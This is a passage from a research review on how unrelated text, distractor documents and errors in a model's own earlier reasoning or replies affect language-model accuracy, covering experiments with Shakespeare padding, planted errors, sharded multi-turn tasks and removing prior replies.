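The traces were shorter than with the problem alone in 29 of the 30 comparisons. The exception was Kimi K2, whose traces were slightly longer when an olympiad problem came second in a conversation. The paired condition is the least clean test, because the other problem is extra work that the model can't ignore.

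Shorter reasoning did not always make answers worse. On the science questions, Gemini 3 Flash used 74% fewer tokens in the second turn, but its accuracy fell by less than one point. It lost 16 points on the paired olympiad problems and no more than 2.5 elsewhere. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b lost 21 points on the science questions when they followed text from Shakespeare.

On MATH-500, an easier set of mathematics problems, even a few hundred tokens of unrelated text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning traces by 18%, and longer additions shortened them by about half. The Shakespeare condition shortened the model's traces by 53% with its reasoning mode on, but shortened its written solutions by only 19% with the mode off.

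Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 olympiad problems 50 times each with Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b. Placing Shakespeare text before the problem lowered accuracy mainly on problems of medium and high difficulty. This makes sense if the models check their work less, because a first attempt at an easy problem is usually right.

The shortening seems to conflict with a result from Lee and colleagues, whose models wrote longer traces as the distractors became more similar to the question. One explanation is that a model can rule out Shakespeare quickly but has to examine a passage that looks useful. Sharing a general topic with the question isn't enough to lengthen the traces, though. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced the plays with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, the two models they tested wrote slightly shorter traces still, and accuracy hardly changed. Lee and colleagues' hard negatives resembled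 the specific question, which may be why the models kept examining them.

### Fewer checks after the first answer

Rodionov and colleagues looked for the point in each trace where the model first stated a possible answer. The table shows how the Shakespeare text changed the average number of tokens before and after that point on MATH-500.

| Model | Up to the first candidate answer | After it |
|---|---|---|
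| Qwen3-32B | 797 → 698 | 2,624 → 1,677 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 574 → 516 | 4,115 → 2,029 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 656 → 638 | 1,273 → 589 |

All three models took almost as long to reach a first candidate answer but spent much less time on it afterwards, which accounted for at least 90% of the shortening. The researchers labelled each sentence in Qwen3-32B's traces by its function and found that the trace ended straight after a statement of the final answer 68% of the time with the Shakespeare text and 57% without it.

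They found no sign that the plays had confused the model about the task. In one trace, Qwen3-32B raised the possibility that a mathematics problem came from *Coriolanus*, rejected it, and continued with the problem.

### The same reasoning with and without the unrelated text

When Shakespeare text precedes the problem, a reasoning trace might end early because of something in the trace itself, such as a simpler line of argument. To rule this out, Rodionov and colleagues cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had Qwen3-32B generate 64 tokens from that point. They kept the reasoning up to the cut the same and changed only the text before the problem.

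With no unrelated text, 21% of the traces ended within those 64 tokens. That share rose to 26% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare and to 46% with 16,000 tokens. Signs of doubt also became rarer. Between no Shakespeare and 16,000 tokens of it, the share of continuations containing "Wait" fell from 11% to 5%, and the share containing "But" fell from 46% to 20%. Because the reasoning was identical, the unrelated text must have caused the difference.

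The result doesn't hold equally for every model, although the paper describes the trend as the same. For Qwen3.5-27B, the Shakespeare text raised the share of traces that ended from 3% to 11% for traces produced with that text, but only from 12% to 15% for traces from problems presented alone. For Gemma 4, it made practically no difference to either kind of trace, but an earlier problem in the conversation raised the share from 35% to 57% for traces from problems presented alone.

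The unrelated text also raised the model's stated confidence. The researchers interrupted Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces 64 tokens before the end and had it rate its partial solution, with and without 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays in the context. For reasoning it had written with the problem alone, it chose the top rating, "Almost certain", 62% of the time without the plays and 90% with them. For reasoning it had written after the plays, the figures were 41% and 85%.

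The effect also appeared halfway through the traces, but it was smaller when the model gave its confidence as a number. Among traces from problems presented alone, the share given the highest score rose only from 86% to 90%. The higher confidence would explain why the model checks less, though the experiment doesn't show that one causes the other.

The most direct test of removal used the olympiad problems. The researchers took each trace the model had written with Shakespeare's plays in its context and added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." to the end. The model then continued with the plays either kept or removed.

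| Condition | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| After Shakespeare | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Extra check, plays kept | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Extra check, plays removed | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Problem alone from the start | 72.7% | 74.5% |

Gemma recovered most of the lost accuracy when it checked again without the plays, but little when they were still present. The difference is 3.5 points, or about 14 of the 400 problems. For Qwen, the difference is only about three problems, which could easily be chance. Both models wrote more during the extra check when the plays were gone. No version of the test removed the plays without asking for a check, so the test doesn't show what removal alone would do at that stage.

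### Asking or training for better reasoning

Because models may check their work less after unrelated text, Rodionov and colleagues tried a strongly worded prompt that demanded maximum effort and the testing of every assumption. When Shakespeare's text preceded the olympiad problems, the prompt raised accuracy from 67.8% to 70.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 67.0% to 70.9% for Gemma 4, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.8% for gpt-oss-120b. With the prompt, gpt-oss-120b's reasoning traces were still about 51% shorter after Shakespeare than with the problem alone, the same reduction as before.

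Training did restore the length. The researchers further trained Olmo-3-7B, a small open reasoning model, on examples, most of which began with Shakespeare or unrelated conversation, and then tested it on MATH-500 with up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated material.

| Material before the problem | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% / 2,671 tokens | 96.1% / 2,869 tokens |
| Shakespeare | 91.4% / 1,908 tokens | 93.8% / 2,806 tokens |
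| Unrelated conversation | 89.1% / 1,611 tokens | 89.8% / 2,606 tokens |

After training, the traces were almost as long with the unrelated material as without it. But the model still lost 2.3 points after Shakespeare and 6.3 after the conversation, compared with 3.1 and 5.4 before training, so shorter reasoning can't be the main reason for the lost accuracy here. The extra reasoning it had learned to write was less useful than it would have been without the unrelated text. This fits the "Wait" test, in which the same instruction to check worked better for Gemma after the plays were removed.

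Lee and colleagues tried to train models directly to select useful material. Ordinary fine-tuning on noisy examples lowered average scores in most of their tests. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, worked better. They tested one version that rewarded only a correct final answer and another that also rewarded the model for writing out the helpful information from its context in a marked section, which a separate model compared with a reference. The table shows the scores on MuSiQue with hard negatives.

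| Model | Before training | Reward for the answer | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.5 | 22.4 | 20.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 46.5 | 50.3 | 51.9 |

The second reward gave the best average over all eleven test sets, but on these multi-hop questions it helped only the largest model. The paper reports an average gain of 55% for Qwen3-4B with random documents, but the individual scores imply a gain of only about 25%. R1-Distill-Llama-8B had scored 60 on MuSiQue with nothing added, so its best result after training recovered only about half of the points it had lost to the hard negatives.

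Lee and colleagues also tried three methods that use a language model to refine the prompt or keep organised notes, but none helped much. The model doing the refining or note-keeping had to read the same noisy text, so it often left in some of the distracting material and sometimes removed information that the question needed.

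## Wrong and stray steps in a model's own earlier reasoning

Unlike unrelated text such as Shakespeare's plays, a model's own earlier reasoning may contain a wrong solution to the problem it is solving. Experiments that insert faulty steps into that reasoning suggest that a wrong step usually does more harm than a superfluous one. The main exception is reasoning about a different question, which can divert the model from the original question entirely.

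### A running total with planted errors

The running-total task of Sinha and colleagues is the cleanest test of how wrong earlier steps affect a model. Each turn, the user names one word from a dictionary that gives every word a value between −99 and 99, and the model replies with only the new total. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

Models did the lookup and the addition almost perfectly when the researchers tested each separately, and most also got the first turn right. Yet the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. If every step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the number of steps at which half the runs are still perfect is

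$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

An accuracy of 99% per step would give about 69 steps, and 15 steps corresponds to about 95.5%. But the accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on.

Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier replies themselves and found evidence of two causes of lower accuracy in later turns. Even when every earlier reply was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 because of the long context. Accuracy fell further when they planted errors in the earlier replies, and the drop grew with the number of errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a transcript full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

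A turn counts as correct if the model adds the new value properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the history gives 60 instead of 57 and the next value is −45, a reply of 15 is correct. The extra drop in accuracy after planted errors therefore doesn't come from inheriting a wrong total. Length and irrelevance can't explain it either, since the correct and faulty histories differed only in their numbers.

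### What size and written reasoning changed

Larger model size removed most of the accuracy loss from long context, but not the self-conditioning. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

Reasoning traces did remove the effect of earlier wrong answers. With thinking mode on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every answer was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning trains these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text, and because the earlier traces were no longer in the context. The new traces didn't refer back to the earlier answers, so the models presumably added up the values again from the user's messages.

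With ordinary chain-of-thought, Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when the history included worked steps. When the researchers left the steps out, the models imitated the bare answers and stopped writing steps.

Asking the models to recheck the total at every turn had mixed results. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns worked better, and the fewer turns it saw, the longer it stayed accurate. It could do without the earlier turns because the task requires only the last total and the new word. Removing turns also shortens the context, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of earlier errors than the planted histories are.

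Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed runs by AI agents. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the household simulation ALFWorld. These figures are rough, since an agent may repeat a mistake because it is unable to do the task. An agent's mistake can also change something outside the transcript, such as a file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that experiments with planted histories have no outside environment for a mistake to change.

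### A wrong calculation against a superfluous one

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, compared several faults within a single problem. They gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it, once with the beginning intact and once with a change. They used 100 problems for each kind of change. The table shows accuracy before and after for six of the models.

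| Model | Wrong calculation | Superfluous steps | Missing steps | False claim beside the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% → 22% | 99% → 93% | 78% → 63% | 86% → 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% → 39% | 95% → 97% | 91% → 91% | 95% → 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% → 61% | 89% → 89% | 92% → 89% | 90% → 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% → 73% | 100% → 96% | 97% → 97% | 97% → 99% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% → 92% | 99% → 99% | 98% → 98% | 98% → 98% |
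| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% → 99% | 98% → 99% | 98% → 98% | 99% → 100% |

Across all 13 models, a wrong calculation lowered accuracy by 18 points on average, and unnecessary steps lowered it by 0.4. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives half away. The altered solution gave his total as 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 without mentioning the error. In another problem, the altered solution gave $40 minus $7 as $89. Gemini 3 Flash labeled this a typo, recalculated and got the right answer.

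The comparison is biased towards making superfluous steps look less harmful, though. In the example that Aravindan and Kejriwal print, the solution with superfluous steps already contains the final answer, so the model only has to repeat it. The solutions with a wrong calculation stop at the error, which leaves the model more to do.

In the last column, the correct equation stays in place, and a sentence after it attributes a false version to the problem's author. Accuracy fell by only 3 points on average, so a false statement seems to lower accuracy mostly when the next step has to use it. The padded example also gets two people's ages in 2025 wrong, but no later step depends on them.

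### Reasoning about a different question

Irrelevant reasoning can nevertheless be very harmful. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, placed text at the very start of a model's reasoning trace and let the model continue from there. They mainly used the R1-Distill models, open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. The inserted text was one of four kinds:

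- Uninformative: rambling such as "Let me break this down", with nothing about the problem.
- Irrelevant: reasoning about some other question, such as photosynthesis when the problem is about a polynomial.
- Misdirecting: reasoning about a slightly altered question, such as finding $p(6)$ for a different polynomial instead of $p(8)$.
- Incorrect: a faulty solution to the right question, written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

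All four kinds of thought lowered accuracy. Irrelevant thoughts, incorrect thoughts and complete misdirecting thoughts did the most damage, and in the worst case a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. Yet when the researchers separately asked the models whether an irrelevant thought addressed the question, the larger models were almost always right.

The researchers read 30 failures in which the 70B model had received only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought. In 28 of them, the model continued the irrelevant reasoning. In 29, it questioned details of that reasoning but did not recognize that it was solving the wrong problem. On these short insertions, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

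A reasoning trace that opens with photosynthesis is irrelevant in a different way from a padded solution. It gives the model a new question to answer, while padding such as remarks about Rachel's age in 2025 leaves the original question in place.

Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect thoughts and for complete misdirecting thoughts, but the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy. A general instruction to look for mistakes had almost no effect.

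### A bad step in a trace that was going well

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports much better results. The researchers took correct reasoning traces from nine reasoning models, cut them off at points from 10% to 90% of the way through, and altered the text at the cut. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of unrelated reasoning. Each model then continued from its own altered traces eight times, and the researchers counted a problem as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

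Most models recovered nearly every time. On logic problems, the researchers also inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. QwQ-32B's accuracy fell only from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's fell from 95% to 88%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63% to 46%.

Recovering from irrelevant material took more tokens than recovering from a wrong step, even though the models usually dismissed the irrelevant material in the end. The models' traces were 53% to 665% longer than the originals after a Wikipedia paragraph, while a wrong step lengthened them by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models.

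Two features of the experiment may make the models look more robust than they are. It used only problems that all the models had solved, which left out hard problems, where a wrong step might be harder to spot. Another language model also wrote the inserted errors, and the paper's example of a wrong step is correct. It restates the problem's condition that when a 5 is placed in front of a two-digit number, giving 500 plus the number, the result is 12 less than nine times the number.

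The most harmful change overall was paraphrasing the trace while keeping its content. The models normally expressed doubt in about 15% of sentences. The paraphrases contained about half as much doubt, and so did the reasoning the models wrote after them. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that phrases like "let me check" help models recover. The style of a history can therefore reduce accuracy even when every step is right and relevant.

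### Why some models recover and others don't

In these two studies of reasoning traces, Yang, Lee and colleagues often inserted a complete line of thought, while von Recum and colleagues changed a single step in most conditions. Differences in training can't explain the contrast between the studies, because both tested R1-Distill models of 7, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The position of the stray reasoning also matters. A model interrupted partway through can return to its own correct reasoning, but a model whose trace begins with someone else's reasoning has only the question to return to. In von Recum and colleagues' logic problems, adding "Wait" after unrelated reasoning raised the share of robust problems by an average of 20.5 points at the 10% point, but by less than 7 points at the 90% point. Without "Wait", the share at the 10% point must have been below 80%, so stray reasoning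 near the start was a problem in this study too.

Models also need space in their output to correct earlier mistakes. In the running-total task, the models without reasoning traces had to reply with only a number, so they couldn't note a possible error or redo the sum.

Training does help to explain why ordinary chat models fare worse than reasoning models. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and tested 14 open models without reasoning training. The measure is

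$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that reached the right answer in 80% of cases after a user's error would do so in only about 28% when the same error was in its own reply. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models often had the knowledge needed to correct the error.

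Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for chat models, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large datasets of reasoning traces, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76%.

It is less clear whether authorship explains the result. Models begin a new reply after an error in the user's message but continue mid-answer after an error in their own reply, and Tsui's design can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of who wrote the error. Natural mistakes were also much harder to catch than planted ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and missed and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4% to 11%.

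### Repeated mistakes and complete wrong solutions

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, studied what happens when nobody corrects a wrong answer. In one condition, the user suggests the wrong answer along with the problem. In the other, the transcript shows the model giving the wrong answer in up to ten earlier turns, while the user only repeats the question. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters.

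On 43 spatial reasoning problems, the three commercial models' accuracy fell by an average of 39% after a user's wrong suggestion and 37% after the model's own supposed mistakes. On programming problems, the falls were 45% and 36%. Each model's programming test used 50 problems that it had failed at its first attempt, so those figures are for harder problems than is typical.

The losses grew with repetition. In three small models, one earlier mistake lowered average accuracy by 10% to 42% and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. The models were largely repeating the mistakes they saw. On four-option science questions, 75% to 99% of the seven open models' wrong answers matched the planted wrong answer after ten turns, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three wrong options.

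This differs somewhat from self-conditioning. In the running-total task, each turn needs a new number, so copying an old answer is of little use, and the model becomes less accurate in general. Nam and colleagues' models instead converged on one particular answer, the planted one, whether it was wrong or right. Contextual entrainment would predict this, but a tendency to agree with the conversation would produce the same result.

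The user's errors and the model's own caused fairly similar losses, which seems to conflict with the blind spot Tsui reported. But the model began a new reply in both conditions, and perhaps that matters more than who made the mistake.

Nam and colleagues planted wrong answers in the prompts during reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway. Compared with the same training without planted errors, this raised accuracy by an average of 43% when the context contained the model's mistakes and 60% when it contained the user's. The gains varied widely. With three earlier mistakes in the context, Gemma 2 2B averaged 63% on social reasoning after the new training and 25% after training without planted errors, while Qwen3-4B averaged about 58% on logical and scientific questions after either. The new training also didn't reliably make the models better at correcting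 themselves over several attempts, since a model that ignores a wrong answer may still be unable to find the right one.

A complete wrong solution can mislead even reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 of them a failed draft and told them to verify it before solving the problem. On ten competition problems, one draft lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 52% to 18% and Qwen3-32B's from 65% to 41%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 89% to 88% on that set, but from 91% to 85% on another. Many models still lost accuracy even when they were told that the draft was wrong.

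Qwen3-32B was one of the models that ignored wrong totals in the running-total task. A model can recalculate a wrong total, which is only a number, but a failed draft also gives it a method to imitate. Cheng and colleagues found signs of this imitation in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. When the context included a failed draft, the models' new attempts were closer in structure to that draft than the attempts they made without it.

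### How a wrong bridge spreads

Suppose the family puzzle also includes the facts that Cara is Gil's mother and Finn is Hana's father, and the task is to find Ana's great-grandchild. A mistake at the first hop then changes every later hop.

| Hop | Correct reasoning | After a wrong bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana's child is Ben | Ana's child is Eli |
| 2 | Ben's child is Cara | Eli's child is Finn |
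| 3 | Cara's child is Gil | Finn's child is Hana |

Only the first statement in the right-hand column is false. The other two are true, and each follows from the one before, but they are irrelevant to Ana. A model that checks its second and third steps against the puzzle will find nothing wrong, so it has to recheck the first step to find the error.

A correct but unnecessary step doesn't affect later steps in this way. If the model notes that Eli's child is Finn and then writes that Ana's child is Ben, the next hop still starts from Ben. The note may pull some attention towards Finn, but no later step depends on it.

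The error spreads even without self-conditioning. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, the second and third hops would both count as correct. Self-conditioning would also make a new mistake at those hops more likely, and a new mistake would rarely lead back to Ana's family.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI agents, which may build on a wrong table or a mistaken assumption for many steps and produce results that are "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong". Removing the finished steps doesn't necessarily remove the mistake. If a system keeps only the restated question "Who is Eli's grandchild?" and the facts needed to answer it, the mistake remains, but the system no longer has the sentence that would reveal it, "Ana is the mother of Ben".

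## Removing the model's earlier replies from a conversation

In a conversation, the mistake can be a guess the model made before it had all the facts, such as the early answer "Eli" in the family puzzle. One remedy is to delete the model's replies and keep the user's messages, which contain every fact. This works well in some experiments, but in the largest and newest comparison the average gain is small, and removing the replies makes some conversations fail that would otherwise have succeeded.

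### Problems that arrive in pieces

Laban and Hayashi split the instructions for 600 tasks into pieces, or shards. The tasks were of six kinds: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving GSM8K problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. They tested 15 models, with ten runs per task. On average, scores were 39% lower when the shards arrived one at a time than when the model received the original task in one message. When the models received all the shards in a single list, they kept 95% of their original scores, so rewording the tasks as shards explains little of the loss.

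The scoring was lenient for the conversations. In four of the six kinds of task, a run counted as a success if any reply contained a correct answer, so a model often had several chances.

Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs; the models could often still solve the problem. For each task, the researchers took the 90th percentile of the ten scores as the model's best case and the 10th as its worst. The best case fell by only 16%, but the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points.

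Laban and Hayashi attribute much of this to premature answers. In the programming and arithmetic tasks, the model averaged 31% in conversations where it first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64% in those where it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and the problems that lead a model to answer early may also be harder. But later replies did seem to build on earlier ones. Even correct final programs were 27% longer on average than correct programs written from the full instructions.

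Translation was an exception. When each turn added two sentences to a document, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated it about as well as when they received it all at once. New sentences don't make the earlier translations wrong, whereas a new fact in an arithmetic problem can change the answer.

The researchers also tried having the user repeat all the shards, either once at the end or at every turn. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

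| Model | Original task | Shards as one list | One shard per turn | All repeated at the end | All repeated at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 84% | 50% | 67% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 59% | 77% | 65% |

Repeating the shards at the end puts the whole problem in the last message, just as the single list does. The main difference is the earlier conversation, and the two models scored 18 and 14 points lower with it included. The user's earlier messages were correct, so the model's replies are the likelier cause, although the extra length could also contribute.

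All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

### Multi-hop questions in pieces

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) applied the same method to 750 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and two similar test sets. In one question, a clue refers to something created by the actor who voices the cartoon character Glenn Quagmire. The model has to identify this actor, the bridge entity, before it can use the clue.

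When the ten models had no documents to consult, their average F1 fell from 23 to 19. Rewording the question as a list of clues caused 2.5 points of the loss, and spreading the clues over several turns caused the other 1.5. When a search system supplied documents at every turn, F1 fell by 5.1 points, or about 12%. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the most accurate model in the study, lost 5.4.

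These losses are much smaller than 39%, but the tasks, models and scoring all differ, so they don't show that newer models have overcome the problem. Handa and Azad also kept the model's replies in every conversation, so their results measure how much performance drops when a multi-hop question is spread out, but not how much removing the replies would help.

### The same user messages with and without replies

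Şenol's first study, in which GPT-4o-mini solved more sharded problems without its earlier replies, also covered two other models. If $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$ and $r_t$ is the model's reply, the two contexts are:

$$\text{full history: } (u_1, r_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, u_t) \qquad \text{user's turns only: } (u_1, \ldots, u_t)$$

The 48 arithmetic problems had four to nine shards each. At every turn, the model had to end its reply with either a number or a statement that it needed more information, so it didn't have to guess. The table shows how many problems each model had solved at the last turn.

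| Model | With its replies | Without its replies | Solved only without | Solved only with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33 (69%) | 43 (90%) | 12 | 2 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 41 (85%) | 46 (96%) | 6 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 (6%) | 17 (35%) | 16 | 2 |

The differences are statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B but not for Llama-4 Scout. Only seven problems had different outcomes in Llama-4 Scout's two conditions. They split six to one, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

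When its earlier replies were left in the context, Mistral-7B tended to output another request for more information at the last turn, even though it already had everything it needed. Its failures were often of this kind rather than errors of reasoning. A model that has generated "I need more information" five times may continue the pattern. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the earlier replies were reasonable when the model generated them.

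Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with four models on 103 sharded problems from the same source. Removing the replies recovered only part of the lost accuracy. In some of the cases that this fixed, the model had invented a detail in an early turn and kept using it. In another, it had carried a faulty argument through several turns and concluded that the problem was impossible.

### A smaller gain in a larger test

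In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B) on all six kinds of sharded task. They took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced all of the model's replies before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final reply again. The average score rose by only 2.7 points, from 55.0 to 57.7.

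Results varied widely around that average. Scores rose by 22 points on tool calls but fell by 13 on programming. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15 points across the tasks, so the other four models must have gained about 7 on average. Programming scores may have fallen because models could no longer reuse earlier drafts of a program in the final one. The researchers' limit of 1,000 tokens per reply may also have contributed, since a model without its earlier work has to fit the whole solution into the last reply.

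In the four kinds of task where an answer is either right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the models' answers varied between runs even at the setting meant to prevent this. Rerunning the conversations with nothing replaced would show how many.

The study's best evidence comes from a test that controlled for length. In 264 conversations, Li and colleagues also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by 6.8 points with these long replacements and by 6.9 with the single word. The gain therefore came from removing what the replies said, not from shortening the context.

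The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when given the full task. After each replacement, the model rewrote its later replies while the user's messages stayed the same. About 58% of the replacements made no difference, 32% helped and 11% hurt. At least one replacement helped in 64% of the conversations, but this figure overstates the benefit. The researchers had selected conversations that went badly and tried about six replacements in each, so some would have improved by chance.

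The effect of replacing a reply barely depended on how close the reply was to the end of the conversation. A rule such as "delete everything but the last few replies" would therefore not reliably identify the harmful ones.

This is the most current of the direct comparisons because it includes GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, but it includes none of the flagship models released in autumn 2026. The replay also keeps the user's messages the same, though a real user who received a different reply might have written something else next.

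### A hundred turns of bookkeeping

Şenol's second study replaces the transcript with a state. In each conversation, the user reports events about a budget, warehouse stock, laboratory containers or a chain of project deadlines over 100 turns, and asks one question per turn. For example, turn 7 might report that warehouse B received 40 crates of a part, and turn 8 might ask how many crates of that part the warehouse now holds.

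The separate program that computes this state, called the solver, also computes the correct answer at every turn. The model receives either the full history or just $(s_{t-1}, u_t)$, where $s_{t-1}$ is the state after the previous turn and $u_t$ is the new message. In the warehouse example, the shorter context contains the current stock and the new message, but no earlier messages or replies.

Şenol adjusted the difficulty for each model so that the questions were neither too easy nor too hard. Each model then worked through both versions of 30 conversations.

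| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Correct state, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Over all 100 turns, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher with the correct state than with the full history. In conversations where the questions stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the full history and 82% to 86% with the correct state, so harder questions can't explain the drop in accuracy with the full history.

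However, the solver had already worked out the correct state at every turn, so the result is an upper reference for what a summary could achieve. It does not test summaries that a model writes. Such a summary could leave out a delivery or preserve a wrong total, and the mistake would carry into every later answer.

The study also has no version with only the user's messages. The collapse could come from the model's wrong replies, the length of the transcript, the number of updates to track, or all three.

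When ordinary software can keep an exact record, as it can for a budget or a warehouse, that record is a much better memory than the transcript. Using it here also cut the input at turn 100 from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred.

The three models are weak by current standards. Şenol tried to include Gemma 4 31B, but it was too accurate even on the hardest questions available. The study therefore can't show whether a stronger model's accuracy would collapse in the same way.

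### Real conversations

People change the subject, ask for corrections and refer back to what the model wrote. They don't usually reveal a problem one fact at a time. Huang and colleagues used 350 logged conversations, mostly of five to ten exchanges, to compare the full history with four reduced versions. They tested Qwen3-4B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.2. In the main experiment, the earlier replies came from the logs, so the model being tested had usually not written them.

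GPT-5 judged the replies. For each turn, it read the conversation and two new replies in random order, one written with the full history and one with a reduced history. It then chose the better reply, or a tie, once for quality and once for staying on topic. One of the researchers checked 80 of its decisions and agreed with 74 on quality and 75 on staying on topic.

The table shows how many of the four models did about as well with each reduced version as with the full history.

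| What the model saw besides the current message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's turns and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 | 4 |
| The last exchange only | 3 | 4 |
| User's turns only | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

"About as well" is a lenient standard, because it includes differences too small for the sample to detect. Deleting the whole history still didn't meet it for any model on either measure, even though GPT-5 classified 36% of the later messages as new requests that make sense without any history. Replies to the other messages evidently got worse by enough to lower the overall results.

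Removing only the model's replies did the most harm when the user referred to them. In one conversation, the user asked for references and later wrote, "The second one is not working." Without the earlier reply, the model can't identify that reference. On such messages, the replies GPT-5.2 wrote without its earlier ones won only about 30% of the comparisons.

In the main experiment, the earlier replies usually came from another model, so the experiment doesn't quite test whether models benefit from their own. When the researchers used each model's own replies instead, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and gpt-oss-20b did better with those replies removed, but Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still wrote better replies with them included. GPT-5.2 is the strongest of the four, so it isn't safe to assume that capable models would do better without their earlier replies.

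### How an earlier reply gets into the next one

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors, made-up content or stylistic habits that carry over from one of a model's replies to later ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 found it in 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies (14%) and in 59 of 150 conversations. In the most common form, GPT-5.2 kept to the assumptions or task of an earlier reply when the user had asked for something else.

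In one conversation about programming, the user asked for a function to plot data with UMAP, a method for displaying complex data in two dimensions. GPT-5.2 chose the Jaccard distance measure, which suited the data. Two turns later, the user wrote "Use TSNE instead", naming another such method. With its earlier code in the context, the model kept the Jaccard setting in the new function, which Huang and colleagues count as a bug. Without the earlier code, it used standard settings. The judge gave the version with the Jaccard setting 3 out of 10 and the other version 8.

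The user's messages were enough here because they described the plot the user wanted, including what it should display and which method to use. The removed reply could have added only the old code.

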